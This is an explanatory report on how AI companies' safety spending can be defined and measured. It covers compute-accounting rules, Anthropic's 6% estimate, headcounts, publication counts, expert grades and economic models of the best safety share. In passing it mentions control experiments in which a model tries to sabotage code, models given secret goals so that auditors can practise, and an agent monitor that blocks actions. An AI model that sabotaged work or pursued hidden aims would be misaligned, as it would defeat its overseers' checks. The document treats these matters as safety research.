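Their method is harder to apply to a budget, because it grades tests and a manager has to classify projects, usually before there are any results. The correlations may also reflect some safety work, because the companies with the strongest models could afford more of that too. A fault that lessens as models get stronger can still be worth fixing if it lessens too slowly. The correlations were measured on models from 2024 and earlier, and the tests had little to do with hidden aims or with agents that work unsupervised for hours.

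### A definition built for a limit on compute

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, don't try to measure the true effect of each project, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy for that. They want to slow AI progress by restricting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, either by law or through voluntary commitments. A restriction needs a standard definition of capability work, and they set three requirements for one:

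- Cutting the compute spent on capability work, as defined, should slow AI progress substantially.
- It should still do so when companies adjust or rename their projects to escape the definition.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Counting everything an AI company does as capability work is a very simple rule that meets all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some of it. Companies can then use the remaining compute to make AI safer, and giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. The exempt categories include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both exemptions, so that such work would count toward the restricted total.

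They also say they would much rather count a harmless project as capability work than exempt one that speeds up AI. This makes sense for a limit, because a company close to its limit has a strong motive to call a capability experiment safety research, and a single large mislabelled training run could defeat the limit's purpose. But an interpretability project counted as capability work has to compete with training runs for the permitted compute, and it may lose. The preference also makes the leftover safety share a cautious estimate, which is useful to a sceptical outsider but likely to be lower than the real amount of safety work.

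Westover and Sheffield pay little attention to activities that use very little compute, since these barely affect the total, and this avoids a lot of argument over small projects. But the compute an activity uses is a poor guide to its influence. For the largest model in Ouyang and colleagues' work, the human-feedback stage took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. A limit on compute would restrict many ideas that took little compute to develop, once a company used them in a large training run. However, it would have prevented little of the gain from human feedback, because OpenAI could add that to a model it already had.

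### Counting any gain in capability

Larsen and Dean published their proposal in the same week for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop. They want companies to report regularly on how they use their compute, and an independent auditor to check the reports. They classify compute as capabilities compute if the work has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports these activities. Read literally, this definition counts both human feedback and the research on induction heads as capabilities work.

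Compute for misuse classifiers and compute for serving customers each have their own category outside research, except for the part of serving that the company later feeds back into training. Larsen and Dean divide internal use of models, which includes tests and coding agents, according to whether it has significant effects on capabilities. They call the remaining research "non-capabilities R&D" and use "safety research" as another name for it. But the two can differ, since a study of which menu layout customers prefer would improve neither capabilities nor safety.

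Larsen and Dean's wording also leaves some room for interpretation. They define capabilities compute by "any" positive effect, but they describe non-capabilities research as having minimal effects, which is a looser standard. Nearly everything a company learns about its models might help someone improve them, so a strict reading of "any" would leave very little safety research. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact border isn't that important as long as a company can't get large capability gains from exempt compute.

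That is a fair position if the purpose is to cap capability research, a policy that *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares with delays in using new models for AI research. It doesn't work for measuring the safety share, which is much smaller. Suppose the company in Larsen and Dean's example reclassified projects that used 2% of its compute from capability to safety. Capability research would fall from 64% to 62%, which hardly matters to a cap. Safety research would rise from 4% to 6%, and the company could announce that it had increased its safety research by half.

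### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 to show the public what happens inside an AI company, including how it allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. It is clear what the 6% is a share of, but comparing it with another company's figure also requires knowing how each company classified work that makes AI both stronger and safer, such as human-feedback training.

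Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can confirm from records how much compute a job used, such as 10,000 chip-hours, but may still disagree with the company about whether the job was safety research.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic also warned that safety research's share of compute doesn't represent the whole effort, because this research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team of 30 people who design tests and read transcripts might barely add to that share.

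Counting publications gives more weight to such work, but the results can mislead when a company changes how much of its other research it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a steady fall in the safety share of Anthropic's published research, but suggests that the company may simply have begun to publish more of its capabilities work. If a company kept publishing 20 safety papers a year while its other papers rose from 20 to 60, its safety share would drop from 50% to 25% with no loss of safety research.

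### Eight projects, three answers

Imagine a company that uses 1,000 units of compute in a month, apart from what it uses to answer customers. It spends 800 of these on experiments and training runs that everyone agrees are capability research. The other 200 go to eight projects, each of which the company could honestly describe as making AI safer:

- **Misuse filter:** a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons.
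- **Interpretability tool:** a program that finds patterns inside the company's newest model.
- **Reliability fix:** a change that makes one office product ask before it deletes a file.
- **Dangerous-ability test:** a check on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.
- **Human-feedback training:** a stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones.
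- **Control experiment:** a trial in which one model tries to sabotage code and another tries to catch it.
- **Hidden-aim model:** a model with a secret goal, on which auditors can practise.
- **Supervision method:** a way for a weaker model to train a stronger one reliably.

The table classifies them by the company's stated purpose and by the two proposals. For Westover and Sheffield, "narrow" is taken here to mean that the results serve one safety purpose or one product and would do little to make models generally more capable. For Larsen and Dean, the table uses the strict standard of any positive effect.

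| Project | Units | Stated purpose | Westover and Sheffield | Larsen and Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | 40 | Safety | Safety | Outside research |
| Interpretability tool | 30 | Safety | Safety | Capability |
| Reliability fix | 30 | Safety | Product | Capability |
| Dangerous-ability test | 10 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Human-feedback training | 50 | Safety | Capability | Capability |
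| Control experiment | 10 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Hidden-aim model | 15 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Supervision method | 15 | Safety | Capability | Capability |
| **Safety units, out of total** | | **200 of 1,000** | **105 of 1,000** | **35 of 960** |
| **Safety share** | | **20%** | **10.5%** | **3.6%** |

The highest share is more than five times the lowest. Larsen and Dean's total is smaller because the misuse filter has left it.

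Several of these classifications are debatable. If the interpretability tool turned out to help researchers design new models, an assessor following Westover and Sheffield might count it as capability work, and the safety share would fall from 10.5% to 7.5%. Under Larsen and Dean's looser standard of minimal effects, the same tool might count as safety research, and the safety share by their method would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. Even the control experiment isn't certain to pass the strict standard, since a model that is good at catching sabotage will probably catch ordinary bugs too.

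Stated purpose is the easiest rule to abuse. The company could raise its safety share from 20% to 30% by counting a 100-unit experiment on better reasoning as safety research, on the grounds that a model that reasons well makes fewer harmful mistakes. Both of the other rules would make this harder, because an assessor would ask what else the results were good for.

A percentage can also hide the loss of small but important projects. If the company cancelled the dangerous-ability test and the control experiment and gave their 20 units to capability research, its safety share by stated purpose would fall from 20% to 18%. But the company would no longer know whether its next model could help make a biological weapon, or whether it could catch a model sabotaging its code.

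A company can avoid much of this confusion by keeping three lines in its accounts instead of two: work that is useful almost only for safety, work that is useful for both safety and capabilities, and capability research. In the example, the first line would include the dangerous-ability test, the control experiment, the hidden-aim model and the misuse filter, for a total of 75 units. The second would include the other four projects, for a total of 125. The case for protected compute is strongest for the first line. The company should also name each project in the second line, and if it changes its classification rules, it should recalculate earlier years under the new ones.

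## Measuring what companies spend now

No leading AI company appears to publish accounts that separate spending on safety from spending on making AI stronger. Outsiders have to rely on partial evidence: Anthropic's estimate of its own chip use, a Bloomberg columnist's count of staff, an analysis of what three companies publish, and grades from a panel of experts. These measure different things, and the company that does best on one measure is sometimes not the best on another.

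### One week of chip use at Anthropic

Anthropic's 6% figure for safety research is a share of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. IT之家 reported that Anthropic called the figure conservative because the company didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research. The figure also leaves out the separate compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers.

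That is a strict rule, close to the one Larsen and Dean propose. Anthropic's figure would be higher under a looser rule. How much higher depends on the amount of compute used for mixed work, which could be considerable.

News outlets disagree about what a second Anthropic figure, about 12%, measures. IT之家 reported it as safety's share of the research and development that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes reported it as the share of the company's research compute that went to this AI-driven work. If IT之家 is right, Anthropic's AI agents use twice as large a share of their compute for safety as the research operation does as a whole. That is plausible, since agents can run tests and read transcripts without training a large model. If EconoTimes is right, the figure doesn't measure safety spending. Until the reports agree, the 12% is a poor basis for claiming that Anthropic's safety effort is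 double the published estimate.

A single week is also a short period for measuring a research programme. Suppose safety experiments take up 60 of the 1,000 units of compute that a company uses for research in an ordinary week, or 6%. If the company then moves 500 units from serving customers to a training run, the safety share drops to 4% until the run ends, even though safety experiments still use 60 units. Averaging over a quarter would smooth out these swings and make it harder for a company to pick a flattering week.

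Even a reliable average would understate safety work that needs little compute, so the percentage is more useful for tracking one company over time, as long as the company measures it by the same rules. Anthropic calls its measurements a prototype, hopes to keep publishing them, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures.

Safety's share of research leaves out safety work that is part of daily operations. Anthropic runs a monitor that checks its AI agents' actions before they happen and can block them. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the monitor had blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and around 50 of the most serious go to a human reviewer. These systems use chips and staff time, but a company could shut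 them down and still report the same research share.

### Counting safety staff

Headcount should capture safety work that uses very little computing power. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of how AI companies staff their safety work and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an entry on a site that collects links, gives the numbers as about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

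Mentat complains that nobody has defined what the estimate measures. The total includes about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. By this count, OpenAI has more safety staff than those two companies combined, which may be true or may only mean that OpenAI gives more of its employees job titles with "safety" in them. A person who tests whether chatbots give harmful medical advice may belong to the safety team at one company and a product team at another.

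The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and office managers. If a third of them worked on research and engineering, which is only an assumption, the same 373 people would make up about 10% of the technical staff. Olson's 3.4% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because Olson's figure is a share of all employees at four companies and Anthropic's is a share of research compute at one.

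A count of full-time safety staff also leaves out part-time effort. If 1,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on security reviews and tests for dangerous abilities, they would contribute as much time as 100 full-time specialists without adding anyone to the count. The count can also overstate safety work, because a person hired for safety may spend half the week preparing a product for launch.

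AI labour is making headcount less informative. IT之家 reported that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Olson's estimate dates from March, near the start of that change. A safety team of 20 people that can use many AI agents may now run more experiments than a team of 60 that can't, so headcount is hard to interpret without a compute figure.

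Job advertisements give outsiders some idea of where staffing is heading. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone could count the safety roles in it each month, although one advertisement may fill several posts or none. The count would also miss departures, which mattered a great deal at OpenAI in 2024.

### Counting publications

Companies publish a good part of their safety research, so anyone can count it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (from 2016 onward), 86 from Anthropic's (from 2021 onward) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index (which starts in 2023). The analysis used Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, to estimate from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded each safety probability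 to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results to show how the safety share changed over time.

OpenAI's curve rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell steadily. The analysis concludes that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to the period around 2023, and that it might rank level with OpenAI if judged only by current output. Titles are weak evidence for these conclusions, especially if Anthropic had begun to publish more of its other work.

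The samples are small for measuring trends. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post can change a year's share by about 17 percentage points. Anthropic averages about 17 posts a year and DeepMind about 78 papers, so reclassifying one item changes their figures less.

Rounding can distort the result further. If ten titles each looked 40% likely to concern safety, rounding would count none of them as safety work, though about four probably were. Titles are also least informative for work that serves both safety and capabilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* names a method, so a classifier given only the title has little basis for choosing between the two categories.

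The three collections also differ in what they include. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which work to show the public on their websites, while DeepMind's index is closer to a full list of its papers. The analysis therefore advises readers to discount the gap between DeepMind and the other two, and suggests that DeepMind's share may be nearer to how its researchers divide their time. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. Counting preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal reviews them, would make the comparison fairer.

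Secrecy probably raises the share of publications that are about safety. A company has stronger commercial reasons to hide its best training methods than to hide a study of how a model works. Suppose it completed 20 safety projects and 100 capability projects, and published all of the safety projects but only one in five of the capability projects. It would publish 20 papers of each kind, so safety would make up 50% of its papers but 17% of its projects. But companies hold back some safety work too. Safety researchers at DeepMind told the analysis's author that it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish.

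A publication count also gives every item equal weight, whether it took one person a week or a large team a year, so a company could double its count by splitting each project into two posts. The count is better evidence of what a company shares than of what it spends. Sharing is still valuable, because other companies can use a published method.

### Grades from an outside panel

The same analysis recommends the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of its own exercise. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey sent to the companies. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their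 grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could threaten humanity. It is the area most closely related to the research budget, since two of its four indicators are technical safety research and support for outside safety research. The other two are the company's strategy and its internal monitoring and control. Anthropic ranked first overall, but no company scored above D+ in this area.

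None of the index's 37 indicators measures budget, computing power or headcount. Many concern conduct that needs little computing power, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or a model's standing instructions. Others concern harm from current products, privacy and military use. A company could raise its grade without funding another experiment, or lower it by weakening a promise to pause development, even if its research spending stayed the same. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping such promises.

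Some reviewers on the panel questioned the field's reliance on interpretability and on reading a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". They might therefore give a company much the same grade even if it doubled its interpretability budget.

The grades also depend partly on what companies disclose. The three companies that failed overall didn't answer the survey, so the panel had less evidence about them. But this doesn't fully explain the low grades, because Z.ai answered and scored almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is consistent with Olson's estimate of only two or three safety staff there.

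The index and the publication count show different trends for the two leading companies. OpenAI's share of safety publications rose in the years to 2025, but its overall index grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C. Anthropic's publication share fell while its grade stayed at C+. Both sets of results may be right, since they cover different periods and a company can publish more safety research while its promises get weaker. Neither measure is enough to determine how much a company spends on safety.

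### Companies without a usable figure

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers appear to have published no figure comparable to Anthropic's 6%. OpenAI's best-known figure, 20% of its compute, was a pledge it made in 2023, and later accounts say its safety team received only 1 to 2%.

The other companies may still spend something on safety research. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, and Alibaba Cloud with safety work in its Qwen model team and the wider company's security team. It found no published safety framework (a document setting out how a company will assess and limit severe risks) at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. But whether a company has a framework doesn't show how many safety researchers it has.

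Epoch AI estimates the compute available to five leading developers from disclosures about power capacity, financial filings and analysts' figures, and converts it into an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimates cover research, training and serving customers together. For Google and Meta, even the total is uncertain, because Epoch AI also has to judge how much of the parent company's computing goes to the AI developer. An error of 10% in that judgement would be larger than a safety budget of 6%, so nobody can find the safety share by subtracting all other uses from the total.

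Financial accounts are more precise, but they don't necessarily show how much a company spends on safety. Epoch AI divided the costs of MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest. Safety spending has no category of its own and could fall under any of these four. Epoch AI couldn't even separate staff from other expenses in Anthropic's figures for 2025.

A company could fill this gap without revealing how it trains its models. It would need to report chip-hours and full-time staff separately for safety-only work, mixed work and capability research.

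### What 6% comes to in money

Outsiders can attempt a conversion into dollars only for Anthropic, because its estimate can be combined with its financial results. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a report on the company's filings by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, gives $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. That is consistent with the $17 billion of revenue that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, using the updated prospectus for the company's share sale.

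The next step is to remove the compute that serves paying customers. Gan reads the company's accounts as placing 62 to 73% of the spending outside that category. Applying Anthropic's 6% to what remains gives a range:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Part not used to serve paying customers | 62%, or $6.2 billion | 73%, or $7.3 billion |
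| 6% of that part | about $370 million | about $440 million |

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 allow a rough check. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute that year, including $4.1 billion, or 60%, on research and training. The same share of $10 billion would be $6 billion, and 6% of that is $360 million, just below the range.

The result is best read as a rough ceiling on the safety compute that Anthropic counted, because Anthropic's 6% is a share of compute for AI research and development, which is less than all the compute that doesn't serve paying customers. The larger total can include compute used by free users and by employees who use Claude for sales or legal work. "Infrastructure" can also cover things other than chips. If a fifth of the $6.2 to $7.3 billion had nothing to do with AI research, the estimate of safety compute would fall to between $300 million and $350 million.

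The high estimate is a ceiling only under Anthropic's strict rule, which excludes safety classifiers and work that also improves capabilities. Including them would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot. The calculation also assumes that one week in July was typical of the whole quarter. If the safety share averaged 8% over the quarter, the high estimate would be about $580 million.

Chip prices also complicate the conversion. 钛媒体 reports that the $9.9 billion included $5 billion for short-term computing, which cost much more than similar computing under multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, it accounted for about $1.7 billion of the quarter's bill. The conversion spreads that premium evenly over all the company's work. But if Anthropic rented the expensive chips mainly to serve customers, and its safety teams used cheaper ones, the safety compute cost less than the table's figure.

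Rising compute prices can also make a safety budget appear to grow when safety research has not. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, of which the same method would attribute $210 million to $250 million to safety. That estimate would rise by more than $160 million by the third quarter, but only because the company's total compute bill grew, since the method assumes the same safety share in both quarters. Judging whether safety research expanded would also require the change in chip-hours.

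The conversion leaves out salaries. Olson's estimate suggests an upper limit on them, since it leaves about 170 safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If all 170 had worked at Anthropic at an average cost of $1 million a year, their pay would have been about $43 million a quarter, roughly a tenth of the compute figure. At $3 million each, including shares, it would have been almost $130 million. Anthropic has hired since March, and nobody outside the company knows the true average, but compute probably costs more than people even in safety research.

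The estimate of $370 million to $440 million is about 4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, and a little over 2% of its revenue. But Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to You, so its safety researchers may now use about as much in three months as the whole company did in that year.

That growth comes mostly from the company's own growth. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing about fourfold each year (You). If a safety team's compute doubled over the next year while the company's research compute quadrupled, the safety share would fall from 6% to 3%.

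## Setting the size of the share and choosing who gives up compute

Researchers outside the companies have asked for much larger safety shares than the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reports. The best-known request is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the article in May 2024.

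The article argued that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, that training bigger models alone wouldn't solve the problems, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These reasons support a large increase, but they would support a fifth or a half just as well as a third. The article describes a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", so the figure looks like a call for rough parity rather than the result of a calculation.

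Bengio and colleagues count interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities toward the one-third share, along with reducing bias, reflecting the values of different populations, and defending against cyberattacks and influence operations. A company therefore needs to decide which work counts before it can know how far it is from a third.

The second proposal ties safety's share of compute to the ability of a company's models. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to give safety 25% of their compute by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The index is Epoch AI's single score for a model's general ability, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

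ptd chose 25% because nuclear plants often put at least 20 to 30% of their capital costs into safety. The 205 comes from comparing two disasters. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, did about $700 billion of damage. The most damaging AI attack so far, in ptd's view, was the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion, when GPT-6 Astra was the strongest public model. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. Getting from $6 billion to $700 billion takes just under seven doublings, or 34 points, and getting there from $3 billion takes nearly eight, or 39 points. Adding these to 169 gives a range of 203 to 208.

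ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified, and the result depends on it. If danger doubled every three points, the same method would give a trigger of 190 to 193. If it doubled every ten, the trigger would be 238 to 248. That would be too late to be useful, since ptd cites an estimate that AI better than the top human experts would score about 210. ptd also says that 25% is "obviously, not enough", and defends it as something companies might agree to now and build on later.

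A much more drastic option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also uses a figure of 25%. It would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that outsiders can inspect, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. ptd's proposal doesn't specify which uses of compute should shrink, so a company could meet it by serving fewer customers and keep developing stronger models at full speed.

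### Comparisons with other industries

The nuclear figure is a share of the cost of building a plant, and much of that money buys equipment whose purpose engineers already understand, such as backup cooling. The closest match at an AI company would be spending on misuse filters, monitors and security. A research share leaves out most of that spending. An AI company that used 25% of its compute to run monitors would resemble a nuclear plant, but it might do no research on finding hidden aims in its models.

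Regulators set safety requirements for nuclear companies, and the cost of meeting them, rather than the companies' free choice, determined the safety share. The figure therefore depends on that industry's rules and technology. If a cheaper cooling system did the same job, the share would fall and the plant would be just as safe.

ptd's damage figures are hard to compare as well. A theft mostly moves money from its owners to the thieves, while a nuclear accident destroys property and makes land unusable. And the worst accident so far is a poor measure of the worst possible one, particularly for a technology as new as AI.

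Bengio and colleagues point to aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. They want AI developers to carry the same burden of proof. Under such a rule, a company spends whatever it takes to make its case, which is less for a weak system than for a powerful one, so nobody has to set a percentage for safety.

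This is a better lesson from those industries than any percentage, but a company can't yet set a budget from it. Bengio and colleagues say that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. An aircraft maker can estimate the cost of a test it has run many times, but an AI company would have to invent some of its tests first, and nobody can say in advance what that will cost.

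### What it would be worth paying

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), starts from the value of the lives at risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, the country's total yearly output, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large, so Jones asks how much similar reasoning would justify spending to reduce it.

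In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after a set number of years. More spending lowers the risk but leaves less to live on. The best choice satisfies this equation:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

- *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk.
- *η* is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
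- *δ* is the size of the risk.
- *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, which is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000.

With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. Spending about 1.8% of GDP would then be worthwhile, counting only people alive today.

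Jones then lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In the main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP |
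|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as much as people alive now | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the sixth row, because less money is then enough to remove most of the risk that can be removed. But if spending is ineffective enough, the best budget is zero, as it would be in the main case if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk.

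Jones ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and somewhere in between in only about 2%. The case for a token budget is therefore weak. If safety spending works at all well, society should do a lot of it, so the main thing to find out is whether it works.

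Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about governments in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without longtermism, the view that decisions made now should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future.

A company can't use these results to set its own safety share. One per cent of US GDP is close to $300 billion a year, about seven times what Anthropic would spend on all its compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The spending in Jones's calculation could also go to regulation, security or pandemic defences, and the calculation is for society as a whole, while a company bears only part of the harm. But the calculation does suggest that AI companies are far from the point at which society would want them to stop adding to safety research,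 provided the research reduces the risk.

### A model of one company's compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the choice within one company. The model begins when AI can automate programming and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Over that period the company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The main version has four equations:

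1. **Shares of compute:** *x* + *s* + *i* = 1
2. **Growth of capability:** d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)
3. **Growth of safety knowledge:** d*S*/d*t* = *σ* × [½ + ½ × √(*s*/0.05)]
4. **Danger at each moment:** *λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × *e*^(−*S*)

In the first equation, *x* is the share of the company's compute for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for customers. The shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. At full speed they are 50%, 5% and 45%.

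The second equation gives the speed at which capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1. *K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *φ*(*F*) grows tenfold over the period because stronger models do research faster. Because of the square root, halving the compute for capability research cuts its speed by about 29%. If the company halved that share throughout, it would finish after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because a slower company reaches the later stages with more chips.

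In the third equation, safety knowledge, *S*, grows at a rate that depends on the safety share. Half of the learning at full speed needs no compute of its own, because a company learns something just by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore raises the rate of learning by about a fifth (½ + ½ × √2 ≈ 1.21).

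The fourth equation combines two kinds of danger: *h*, which builds up with every month that a model of a given ability is in use, and *k*, which comes from each step up in ability, however quickly the company takes it. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, and adding about 0.69 to *S* halves them. At full speed, *S* reaches 1.55 by the end, which removes about 79% of the danger that would otherwise exist then.

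The total danger over the whole period is *H*, and the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

### What a larger share buys

In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of the compute behind the services, so each added chip adds less value than the one before. Customers can therefore give up 22% of their compute before reaching the 11.5% limit. Their share falls from 45% to 35.2%, and the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%. Capability research keeps its 50%, so every new model arrives on time.

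The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 57.7%. The table compares this with the results for two other shares, calculated with the same equations. In every row, customers give up the compute and the shares stay constant.

| Safety share of all compute | Customers' share | Rate of safety learning | Loss of customer services | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
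| 5% | 45% | 1.00 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.21 | 6% | 65% | 20% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 1.36 | 11.5% | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25% | 25% | 1.62 | 25% | 46% | 12% |

The last row matches both proposals above, because if capability research takes 50% of all compute and safety takes 25%, safety also gets a third of research compute. Raising safety's share of all compute from 5% to 10% lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points for each point of compute, but raising it from 14.8% to 25% lowers the chance by little more than one. Each further point also costs customers more.

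The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project and treats as the top of a range. The 25% is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that AI with bad aims takes over by 2100, and Gan notes that surveys of researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%. In the model, the same increase in safety research removes about 38% of the total danger, *H*, whatever the starting risk. The reduction in percentage points depends almost entirely on that starting risk: about 17 points from 75%, about 9 from 25% and about 2 from 5%.

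The productivity of safety research, *σ*, is also a judgement, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Gan set *σ* so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Under that assumption, the 14.8% share leaves a 57.7% chance of catastrophe. That chance would be 62.9% if the pause cut the risk only to 50%, and 51.7% if the pause cut it to 30%.

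### Spending more at the start

The company can get more safety from the same budget by changing the safety share over time. Suppose it gives safety research 25.8% of its compute until capability is 30% of the way to the end, and then returns to 5%. Customers lose no more than before, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 52.1%. With twelve stages, the best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and reduces the share in steps until it returns to 5% at the halfway point. That lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51.0%, or to 13.8% if the chance started at 25%.

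Early safety research protects against more of the danger and takes fewer services away from customers. The company has fewer chips at the start and its models are weaker, so a given share of compute provides fewer services than it will a year later.

Better models could make later safety research more productive, as Anthropic's experiment with AI research agents suggested. Gan finds that this could outweigh the reasons for starting early only if productivity more than tripled over the period. This assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. If more chips also mean more learning, the case for starting early is weaker, though the larger amount of danger ahead still favours it.

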